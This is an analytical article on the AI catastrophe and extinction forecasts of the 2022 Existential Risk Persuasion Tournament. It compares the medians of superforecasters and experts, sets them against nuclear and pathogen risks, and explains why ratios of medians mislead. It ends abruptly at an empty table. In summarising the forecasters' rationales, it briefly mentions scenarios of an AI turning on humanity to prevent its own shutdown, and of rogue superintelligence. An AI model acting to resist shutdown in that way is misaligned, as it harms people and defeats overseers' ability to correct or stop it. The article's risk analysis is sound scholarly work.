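# AI catastrophe and AI extinction forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: the gap between them and what it shows

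## The tournament and its two questions about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about the largest disasters humanity could face in the twenty-first century. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. They estimated the probabilities of catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and other causes, debated them with one another for months, and could revise their forecasts.

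Two of the questions were about deaths from AI. The catastrophe question was whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the extinction question was whether it would wipe out humanity or come very close. For 2100, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and the AI experts' were 12% and 3%. The extinction forecast was therefore about a sixth of the catastrophe forecast among superforecasters and a quarter among AI experts. These fractions may reflect how deadly the forecasters thought an AI disaster would be, or how likely they thought some people would be to survive it. Whether they do depends first on who the forecasters were, exactly what they were asked, and what they stood to gain from answering carefully.

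All the figures are beliefs of 2022. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October of that year, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why the organisers ran it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent years running tournaments on geopolitical and economic questions, in which some amateurs were at least as accurate as experts. Those questions resolved quickly, unlike questions about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described this problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design paper published three months before the tournament opened. Organisers can strictly score forecasts about next year, but those forecasts may have little to do with the end of the century. Forecasts about 2100 are directly relevant, but nobody can score them in time to be useful. The paper proposed asking both kinds of question and finding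 a substitute for scoring the long-term ones.

Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, gave a more practical reason in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who debate policy on AI or pathogens assume the risks are large enough to matter but seldom state the probabilities they start from. He wanted a public set of probabilities that others could disagree with, and compared it to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have kept since the 1960s.

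The AI questions were a small part of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports 172 questions in total. Only 38, all short-term, had known outcomes when the institute later checked.

### Who took part

Tetlock's team advertised for experts in the spring of 2022 with *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which used the tournament's earlier name. The team wanted people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a short forecasting course that had improved accuracy in a randomised trial. Two analysts then sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed.

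The final count was 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written jointly with the institute, swaps these two numbers, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80. Only experts whose field was AI count as "domain experts" on AI. Of these, 30 answered the catastrophe question and 29 answered the extinction question.

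Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample of their profession. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* picked out two relevant figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on the tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely than their colleagues to take the possibility of extinction seriously. That is a guess, but a worrying one, because there were only 30 AI experts and a few different recruits could have shifted their median noticeably.

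### The four stages

In the first stage, each forecaster worked alone, entering probabilities and writing down reasons. In the second, forecasters joined teams and discussed their probabilities. The third stage opened discussion between superforecasters and experts, who had to address each other's arguments. In the fourth, everyone settled on final forecasts.

The teams also wrote "rationales", which summarised the main arguments their members had made for higher and lower numbers. These documents are the best evidence of what forecasters had in mind when they gave their probabilities. The organisers paid prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which is where the "persuasion" in the tournament's name comes from.

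### What the two questions covered

In the catastrophe question, AI had to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period, or about 800 million people at the 2022 world population. The five-year window excludes slow disasters. If AI wrecked the world's farming and 800 million people died as a result, spread evenly over thirty years, no five-year period would reach the threshold.

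The extinction question, as Hadshar quotes it, was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". It set no period within which the decline had to happen, only a date by which the population had to reach that level. Five thousand people are about one in 1.6 million of those alive in 2022, so "extinction" here includes a world with a few thousand survivors, whatever happened to them afterwards. The very wide range between the two thresholds can be called catastrophe without extinction. It includes both a world that has lost 11% of its people and one with 6,000 people left.

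Forecasters answered each question for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The answers are cumulative, so a disaster in 2029 would count for all three dates, and a consistent forecaster's probability cannot fall from one date to the next.

Both questions required AI to be the cause, and the rationales that Hadshar collected show that the teams interpreted this broadly. Some wrote about a system that turns on humanity to prevent its own shutdown. Others described a pathogen released by accident, armed forces that rely too heavily on AI in strategic planning and end up in an unintended nuclear war, or a cyberweapon from a badly supervised military programme. One team explicitly included the use of narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, in fields that are already dangerous. The forecasts therefore include some probability of familiar disasters in which AI plays a decisive part, as well as rogue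 superintelligence. A nuclear war of that sort would come close to falling under the tournament's separate question on nuclear weapons.

### Why the organisers asked about deaths

Writers on existential risk often consider more than the number of deaths. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This would include a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines or a tyrant. The XPT had no question about such outcomes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers split existential catastrophe into two types, extinction and mass death, which are both measured by the number of deaths.

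The institute does not seem to have explained the choice to count deaths. When a reader of Hadshar's post raised the point on the forum, one of the post's authors, who had not been there when the organisers set the questions, guessed that deaths were easier to define. This fits the 2022 design paper's concern with questions that someone can resolve. A panel could in principle establish whether 800 million people had died, but would find it much harder to establish that humanity had lost its potential. As a result, an AI takeover in which few people die would not count under either question. A later project by the institute asked 22 participants about a broader set of bad outcomes, which included a halving of the population together with a large fall in human wellbeing.

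### Medians

The published figure for each group is a median, the middle value when the forecasts are ordered from lowest to highest. With 88 forecasts, it is halfway between the 44th and the 45th. If five people put the chance of some event at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 30%, the median is 0.4%, while the average is about 6.5%, nearly all of it due to the last person. Extreme answers barely affect the median, which is useful when a few people may have been careless or very alarmed. But this also means that the median can be 0.38% even if a sizeable minority answered 10% or more.

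Karger conceded in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low for that reason. Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that, in the institute's own survey of the general public, people who answered the extinction question in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a much weaker effect among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A sceptic replied that even a much weaker effect could be very large. If the percentage format does raise tiny probabilities more than moderate ones, it would inflate the extinction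 forecasts more than the catastrophe forecasts and make the gap between them look smaller than the forecasters believe it is.

### Reciprocal scoring

In an ordinary tournament, organisers reward accuracy with a rule such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Rules like this, under which forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe, are called "proper".

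The method can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, which for 2050 and 2100 is far too late to pay anyone. It also barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 0.1% receives a penalty of 0.000001 and one who said 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001, although the second thought the event ten times as likely.

For every date after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, so the organisers could calculate the scores as soon as all the forecasts were in.

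The idea resembles Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which the winner is the person who best guesses which faces the other judges will choose. The danger is that everyone converges on a convenient number unrelated to the truth. Karger and colleagues treated this as a problem in game theory. They looked for rules that leave only one equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In that equilibrium, everyone studies the question and submits a best guess at what other thoughtful people will conclude. They proposed that organisers randomly assign forecasters to separate teams and have each team predict the other's median forecast. If the other team is working hard on the question, a forecaster can best predict its answer by doing the same. Collusion and lazy guessing would undermine this, so the rules have to make both impractical.

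Even its inventors described the method as a "silver standard", to be trusted only so far as it proves itself against real outcomes. In the XPT there was a second weakness. The bonus payments went to people who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others well. Nothing in that arrangement directly rewarded a forecaster for the accuracy of his or her own number for 2100, and those are the numbers that make up the medians. The incentive worked at one remove, by giving people a reason to think about the question and to understand the other side. (Those who predicted others best also gave lower forecasts of AI risk, which raises the separate matter of whom to believe.)

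### Four months without agreement

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that after four months of discussion, with money on offer for the best arguments, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. The organisers had some reason to hope for convergence, since the plan, as Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) summarises it, was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement to reach good common predictions.

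Ideal reasoners who regard each other as honest and informed would treat each other's estimates as evidence and shift towards them. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely the further off the prospect of an embarrassing score was. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. However, both observations concern the side more worried about AI, and the superforecasters did not shift their estimates either.

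Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. They had argued in slow comment threads, in teams of about a dozen people who mostly used anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details of the question were no longer fresh in memory. Another thought that team identities had made people stubborn.

Poor conditions for debate probably do not fully explain why the forecasters failed to converge. In the institute's later project with 22 people, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk alone, and Karger judged that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments. The worried group began at around 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and their forecasts again converged very little. The institute had brought these people together because they disagreed so sharply, so they may have been harder to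 persuade than the typical XPT forecaster. Still, the result makes it doubtful that better software or smaller teams would have produced a single agreed forecast in 2022. The tournament instead produced a separate pair of medians for each camp at each date.

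## What each group forecast, for AI and for other causes

Hadshar reports each group's final medians for AI at all three dates. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters: ratio | 1% | 4% | 18% |
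| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts: ratio | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Neither group expected much to happen before 2030. The median forecast for extinction by then was one in a million among superforecasters and one in 5,000 among AI experts. Both groups' medians rise steeply for later dates, more so for extinction than for catastrophe. Between 2030 and 2100, the superforecasters' catastrophe median grows about 200-fold and their extinction median 3,800-fold. The ratio of extinction to catastrophe therefore rises with the date, perhaps because forecasters expected more capable AI later in the century. Most of the increase in the experts' ratio comes by 2050. The superforecasters' ratio is still only 4% then, and it more than quadruples by 2100.

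The superforecasters' 1% ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for 2030 deserves little weight. Their medians were one in a million for extinction and one in ten thousand for catastrophe, the sort of round numbers people choose when they mean "negligible". An extinction median of one in 100,000 would have reflected almost the same view, but the ratio would have been 10%.

The 2100 medians are also sensitive to which forecasters are included. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters and 21 of the AI experts answered a follow-up survey, and Hadshar gives the median tournament forecasts of those people alone. Their medians for AI extinction by 2100 are 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for everyone. Leaving out ten superforecasters and eight experts thus lowers the medians by two fifths and a third. If the catastrophe medians had stayed the same, the ratios of extinction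 to catastrophe would have fallen to 11% and 17%. The catastrophe medians of this smaller group may well have been lower too, in which case the ratios would have changed less.

### Splitting the disagreement about AI

By 2100 the experts' extinction median is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. It would be natural to conclude that the experts thought AI much more likely to finish humanity off once a disaster had begun. But the experts were already 5.6 times higher on catastrophe. Since a group's extinction median equals its catastrophe median multiplied by its ratio, the disagreement splits into two factors:

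3 / 0.38 = (12 / 2.13) × (0.25 / 0.178)

7.9 ≈ 5.6 × 1.4

If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 12% forecast for AI catastrophe but kept their own ratio of extinction to catastrophe, their extinction forecast would have risen from 0.38% to 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%. If they had accepted the experts' ratio but kept their own catastrophe forecast, their extinction forecast would have risen only to 0.53%.

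Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each factor's share can be calculated. The base-10 logarithm of 7.9 is about 0.90, of which 0.75 comes from the catastrophe forecasts and 0.15 from the ratios. On this scale, the disagreement about catastrophe accounts for about 84% of the disagreement about extinction.

For 2050, the experts' median extinction forecast is 37 times the superforecasters'. That is the product of a 6.8-fold difference in the catastrophe medians and a 5.4-fold difference in the ratio of extinction to catastrophe, so the ratio accounts for nearly half of the disagreement on a logarithmic scale. For 2030 it accounts for about a third, but that figure is unreliable because the probabilities are tiny. The two groups' rough agreement on how AI catastrophe relates to extinction therefore holds only for 2100.

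Even the remaining factor of 1.4 may be due to who happened to take part. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement discussed its 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk. The upper end was about twice the lower for superforecasters and three times the lower for domain experts. These intervals describe uncertainty about each group's median forecast, not how unsure the forecasters themselves were. If the AI medians are about as uncertain, 18% and 25% are too close to show that the groups held different views about 2100.

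### Catastrophe without extinction

Subtracting each group's median extinction forecast from its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the probability it gave to an AI catastrophe short of extinction. For the superforecasters, the difference is about 0.7 percentage points by 2050 and 1.75 by 2100. For the AI experts, it is about 3.9 and 9. The estimate is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other, and because the extinction question also counts a decline too slow to meet the catastrophe question's five-year window.

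Disasters with survivors therefore make up three quarters of the experts' catastrophe figure and about four fifths of the superforecasters'. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both catastrophe and extinction. Their forecasts imply a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe with survivors, slightly more than the 8% that the tournament's nuclear experts gave for a nuclear catastrophe of any severity.

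### The forecasts for other causes

The tournament asked about the same two thresholds for nuclear weapons and for disasters that humans do not cause ("non-anthropogenic" events), such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. The Forecasting Research Institute published the nuclear medians in a separate post, in which the domain experts were 13 nuclear specialists.

The organisers left questions about pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about information hazards, the danger that forecasters would come up with harmful ideas while discussing how a plague might kill a tenth of humanity. They put these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, where nobody had to write a rationale. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the answers from the later survey, which 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts completed.

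Each cell below gives catastrophe first and extinction second.

| Cause and group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Ratio, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: superforecasters | 0.5%, 0.001% | 1.83%, 0.01% | 4%, 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear: nuclear experts | 1%, 0.02% | 3.4%, 0.12% | 8%, 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens: superforecasters | – | – | 0.8%, 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens: biorisk experts | – | – | 3%, 1% | 33% |
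| Natural pathogens: superforecasters | – | – | 1%, 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens: biorisk experts | – | – | 0.85%, 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Non-anthropogenic: superforecasters | 0.0026%, 0.0004% | 0.015%, 0.0014% | 0.05%, 0.0043% | 8.6% |
| All causes: superforecasters | 0.85%, 0.01% | 3.85%, 0.3% | 9.05%, 1% | 11% |
| All causes: domain experts | – | – | 20%, 6% | 30% |

Among superforecasters, AI has the highest ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk of any single cause by 2100, at 18%. Non-anthropogenic events come next at about 9%, followed by nuclear weapons at 2%. The two kinds of pathogen together have a catastrophe total of 1.8% and an extinction total of 0.012%, a ratio of less than 1%. Of the two largest risks, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*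 suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

AI's ranking depends on the date, however. For 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' ratio for non-anthropogenic events is 15% and 9%, compared with 1% and 4% for AI. Nobody expects asteroids and volcanoes to become deadlier over the century, and their ratio does not rise. The nuclear ratio, like AI's, does rise, from 0.2% in 2030 to 1.9% in 2100 among superforecasters and from 2% to 7% among nuclear experts.

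The experts' forecasts do not single out AI in the same way. The biorisk experts' ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 33% for engineered pathogens, higher than the AI experts' 25% for AI, and 26% for engineered and natural pathogens combined. But only seven biorisk experts gave these forecasts, so one or two different respondents could have changed the median a great deal. Fourteen had answered the same questions before the tournament.

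Expert figures for non-anthropogenic events are harder to find. A blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), gives the experts' median forecast for such a catastrophe as 0.09% but gives no extinction figure. It also puts their all-cause catastrophe forecast at 28.95%, while the institute reports 20%, so the 0.09% is best treated as provisional.

A high ratio can also come from the way people use percentages. The 478 members of the public whom the institute asked about nuclear weapons gave medians for 2100 of 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction, a ratio ten times the superforecasters'. Their median for extinction was exactly 1% for both 2030 and 2050. Most of them probably treated 1% as the smallest number worth writing down, rather than having concluded that nuclear war would be unusually hard to survive. Someone who never goes below 1% will produce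 a high ratio for any cause with a small catastrophe probability. The biorisk experts' median for extinction by engineered pathogens is also exactly 1%. This may be a coincidence, since they were used to thinking about such risks, but it is another reason to be careful with that 33%.

### Is the disagreement about AI typical?

The table below shows how many times higher the experts' median forecasts for 2100 were than the superforecasters', for each cause with expert figures on both catastrophe and extinction. The last column shows the part of the extinction disagreement that comes from the ratio.

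| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Part due to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 100 | 27 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The catastrophe forecasts already show a larger share of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction for AI than for the other causes. On a logarithmic scale, that share is only about a third for nuclear weapons and slightly lower for engineered pathogens. The catastrophe forecasts for natural pathogens show none of it, because the biorisk experts thought a catastrophe slightly less likely than the superforecasters did but thought extinction more than five times as likely.

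In its announcement, the institute describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. It measures the gap in percentage points, which makes AI stand out because the experts' AI forecasts are so large. Measured as a ratio, the widest gap in the table is over extinction by engineered pathogens, where the groups differ by a factor of 100 but by only 0.99 percentage points. Percentage points are more useful for deciding how alarmed to be, and ratios are more useful for finding where the groups' reasoning differs.

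The institute suggests that the groups' disagreement over nuclear risk may have been more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, and nobody has been able to test the models of it. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team pointed out that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, and could not tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the other way round. Forecasters also noted that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets.

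Other forecasts for 2030 fit the institute's suggestion. The superforecasters' median probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then was 4%, and the nuclear experts' was 4.5%. The experts' forecasts were twice as high as the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe by the same date, and 20 times as high for extinction. Only four nuclear experts answered the first question, so the near-agreement there may be chance. Disagreement about nuclear winter may also explain some of the twofold gap on catastrophe, because many forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity would require either a severe winter or a very large number of weapons aimed at cities.

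The experts' nuclear forecasts show more directly that people can agree about catastrophe and disagree about extinction. The median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% among nuclear specialists, 8% among experts from other fields, and 7.24% among generalists in existential risk. Their median forecasts for extinction were 0.55%, 0.19% and 0.7% respectively, so the generalists' median was nearly four times that of the experts from other fields.

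For engineered pathogens, the disagreement also widens as the disaster gets worse. The biorisk experts' probability that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 2.6 times the superforecasters' (10.25% against 4%). Their probability was 3.8 times as high for the death of more than 10%, and 100 times as high for extinction. The 1% question was part of the main tournament, so these figures do not all come from the same people, but differences in who answered could hardly explain the jump from 3.8 to 100.

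According to Williams, both groups' catastrophe forecasts for pathogens stayed within the same order of magnitude between the surveys taken before and after the tournament. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts fell by an order of magnitude for both natural and engineered pathogens, so the ratio of their extinction forecasts to their catastrophe forecasts must have fallen a long way. The biorisk experts also lowered their forecast of extinction by natural pathogens but slightly raised the one for engineered pathogens, so the groups were further apart on extinction by engineered pathogens after the four-month tournament than before it. Half of the biorisk experts did not answer the second survey, so part of the change in their forecasts may come from who was left. That is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' tenfold drop, because only 16 of the 89 left.

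A disagreement confined to the worst outcomes can still change a practical decision. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used the tournament's biological forecasts to ask whether faster science is worth the risk that terrorists will be able to design new viruses sooner. As yearly rates, the experts' forecasts were about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times as high for extinction. If extinction is excluded, the benefits of science outweigh the expected deaths in his model under either group's forecasts. If it is included, the experts' forecasts count against speeding up science, in one version of the model, for anyone who values the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, reaching the same conclusion requires valuing the long-run future far more highly.

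The AI forecasts for 2050 look more like these cases than those for 2100 do, because the groups' 2050 forecasts differ by a factor of 6.8 on catastrophe and 37 on extinction. For 2100, most of the disagreement about AI was over whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

### All causes together

The organisers also asked for the probability of catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, a ratio of extinction to catastrophe of 11%. The domain experts' medians were 20% and 6%, a ratio of 30%. These experts are presumably specialists from every field, not only the 30 or so in AI. The two groups' ratios differ by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for AI alone.

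These totals come from a separate question, so they are not sums of the forecasts for individual causes. The superforecasters' catastrophe medians for the separate causes add up to about 8%, close to their total of 9%. But their extinction medians add up to less than 0.5%, compared with the 1% they gave for all causes. For 2050, their extinction medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic events add up to 0.04%, compared with 0.3% for all causes.

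The median forecasts for individual causes of extinction do not have to add up to the median forecast for the total. If three forecasters each put 1% on a different cause and nothing on the other two, the median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 1%. This may have happened to some extent in the tournament, but it can't have had a large effect, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with high forecasts for AI tended to have high forecasts for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Some forecasters may also have allowed for causes that the tournament didn't ask about separately, or settled on 1% because it is a round number.

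The all-cause ratios differ widely partly because the two groups expect a different mix of causes. An all-cause ratio is roughly an average of the ratios for the separate causes, weighted by how likely the group thinks each cause is to produce a catastrophe. AI has a high ratio and makes up a larger part of the experts' total, which raises their all-cause ratio. In the sum of the median catastrophe forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, AI accounts for 27% of the superforecasters' total and 50% of the experts'.

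The medians give a rough estimate of how much the mix of causes matters. Summed over the same three causes, they give a ratio of extinction to catastrophe of about 6% for the superforecasters and 19% for the experts. Both are lower than the ratios from the all-cause question because the extinction medians add up to less than the stated totals. If the superforecasters kept their own ratio for each cause but had the experts' mix of causes, their 6% would become 10%. If the experts kept their own ratios but had the superforecasters' mix, their 19% would become 16%. The mix therefore explains between a seventh and two fifths of the difference on a logarithmic scale, depending on which calculation is used.

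Most of the difference therefore comes from the experts' higher ratios within each cause. Pathogens contribute at least as much to it as AI does, although the pathogen contribution depends on the answers of seven people. The gap between 11% and 30% is therefore poor evidence of how differently the two groups saw AI, and the AI medians are a better guide.

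## Whether the ratio is a chance of extinction given catastrophe

For a single forecaster with consistent beliefs, the ratio of the extinction forecast to the catastrophe forecast is very nearly the probability of extinction given catastrophe, but the ratio of a group's median forecasts can be far from that probability. The superforecasters' ratio of 18% for AI by 2100 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they saw an 18% chance of AI killing almost everyone if it killed more than a tenth of humanity. The same caution applies to the AI experts' ratio of 25%.

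The definition of a conditional probability is

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction and catastrophe) / P(catastrophe)

If every extinction is also a catastrophe, then "extinction and catastrophe" is the same event as "extinction", and the formula becomes

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

Forecasts of 2% for catastrophe and 0.5% for extinction therefore imply a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be an extinction. If some extinctions did not count as catastrophes, the ratio would overstate this chance by the probability of such an extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe.

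The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's forecast, which Hadshar lists for comparison, shows how the calculation works for one person. He multiplied his probabilities for a chain of events, each conditional on the ones before. This gave him about 14% for AI systems seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and 5% for an existential catastrophe. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a little over a third, which is his probability of an existential catastrophe given the first outcome, though these events differ from the XPT's. One XPT participant recalled that roughly an eighth of their team had copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers.

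Even when it comes from one person's forecasts, the ratio is not the chance that survivors of a catastrophe later die out. An AI that killed everyone within a week would cause a catastrophe and an extinction at once, and a forecaster who thought extinction could only happen that suddenly could still give a ratio of 25%. The forecasts also stop at 2100, so if a catastrophe struck in 2098 and the last survivors died in 2105, only the catastrophe would count.

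### Could extinction come too slowly to count?

Only the catastrophe question has a five-year window, but humanity could not die out by 2100 without losing a tenth of its members within some five-year period, because a slower decline would take too long.

Suppose the population is 8 billion at the end of 2022 and 5,000 at the end of 2100. It has shrunk by a factor of 1.6 million in 78 years. Those years divide into 16 consecutive periods of five years or less. If the population fell by the same proportion in each period, the fraction *f* remaining after each one would satisfy

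*f*¹⁶ = 1 / 1,600,000, so *f* ≈ 0.41

That is a loss of 59% every five years. A smaller loss in one period would require a larger loss in another, so at least one period must have a loss of 59% or more, nearly six times the threshold for catastrophe. A population that lost 10% in each of the 16 periods would still number about 1.5 billion in 2100.

These are net losses, meaning deaths minus births, so any births during a period mean that more people died than the fall in population suggests. The result also holds if only the deaths of people alive at the start of the period count, which is how the tournament worded its pathogen questions, as quoted in Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. If the population at the end of a period is at most 41% of what it was at the start, at least 59% of the people alive at the start must have died.

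The margin is wider for the earlier dates. Extinction by 2050 would require a loss of at least 91% of the population in some period of five years or less, and extinction by 2030 would require a loss of more than 99.9%. The five-year window is therefore no reason to doubt the ratio, or the estimates of catastrophe without extinction that come from subtracting the extinction median from the catastrophe median.

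### Whether AI would get the blame both times

Both questions also require AI to be the cause, so an outcome could count as an AI extinction without counting as an AI catastrophe. The extinction question counts any fall in the human population below 5,000 that AI causes, whereas the pathogen questions ask whether a pathogen will be "the cause of death" for a given share of humanity. If a panel applied the pathogen wording to the AI catastrophe question, it might hold AI responsible for the fall in population but not for enough individual deaths.

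An AI that prevented births is the clearest example. It would cause the population to shrink without killing anyone, as people died of old age and were not replaced. But this alone could not bring the population below 5,000 by 2100. Even if births had stopped when the tournament closed, the youngest people would be 78 in 2100. World life expectancy was about 73 years in 2019, so many millions of them would still be alive. Extinction by then would require most people to die early, perhaps because an ageing population could no longer run its farms and hospitals. A panel that blamed AI for the extinction would probably blame it for those early deaths too.

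Doubt about the cause does not distort the ratio if it affects both forecasts equally. A panel might be unable to decide whether AI or the generals who relied on it had started a nuclear war, but it would be equally unsure about the cause if the war killed a tenth of humanity or nearly all of it. The ratio is wrong only to the extent that forecasters expected the panel to attribute the same deaths to AI for one question but not the other.

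The error is probably small. Suppose a forecaster gave the superforecasters' median answers, 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and thought that one in ten AI extinctions would not count as an AI catastrophe. That person's probability of extinction given catastrophe would be 16%, instead of the 18% obtained by dividing the two answers.

### Two medians, two different people

Taking medians causes a much larger problem. The table shows two imaginary groups of three forecasters.

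| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Personal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Group B | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |

Both groups have a median of 2% for catastrophe and 0.5% for extinction, so the ratio of the medians is 25% in each, the same as the AI experts' figure for 2100. But the median personal ratio is 50% in Group A and 5% in Group B. Most of Group A think an AI catastrophe is as likely as not to cause human extinction, most of Group B think this is very unlikely, and nobody in either group has a personal ratio of 25%.

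The two medians come from different people. In Group A, the 2% for catastrophe comes from someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible, and the 0.5% for extinction comes from someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but would be very deadly. Dividing one person's answer by the other's gives a ratio that may not match any forecaster's view.

Even more extreme cases are consistent with the same medians. If the first and third members of Group A thought that AI could cause a catastrophe only by causing extinction, the first might give 0.5% for both outcomes and the third 20% for both. The medians would still be 2% for catastrophe and 0.5% for extinction, but the median personal ratio would be 100%.

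If forecasters ranked in the same order on both questions, the same person would supply both medians (or the same two people, in a group with an even number of members), and the ratio would at least describe someone in the middle of the group. The order was probably similar, since people who are alarmed about AI tend to give high answers to both questions, and a consistent forecaster cannot put extinction above catastrophe. Examples as contrived as Groups A and B are therefore unlikely, but the typical superforecaster's own ratio could still be far from 18%. One AI expert skipped the extinction question, so the AI experts' two medians also come from slightly different groups.

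In an older survey that Hadshar lists, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and the probability that it would cause human extinction. Both medians were 5%, which gives a ratio of 100%. The typical respondent is unlikely to have thought that AI couldn't kill a billion people without killing everyone else too. More likely, many respondents chose round numbers, or the two medians came from different people.

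### How far apart the individual forecasts were

This matters mainly because the XPT's participants disagreed with one another. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, examined 163 individual forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, from superforecasters and experts of every kind, and found enormous disagreement. Seven forecasts were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters.

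Grilo converted each forecast *p* into a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, using the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/78). He left out forecasts of zero because he thought nobody could reasonably be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, though he supposed that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". The last column below shows his yearly figures converted back into probabilities by 2100.

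| AI extinction, zeros excluded | Yearly risk | Equivalent by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
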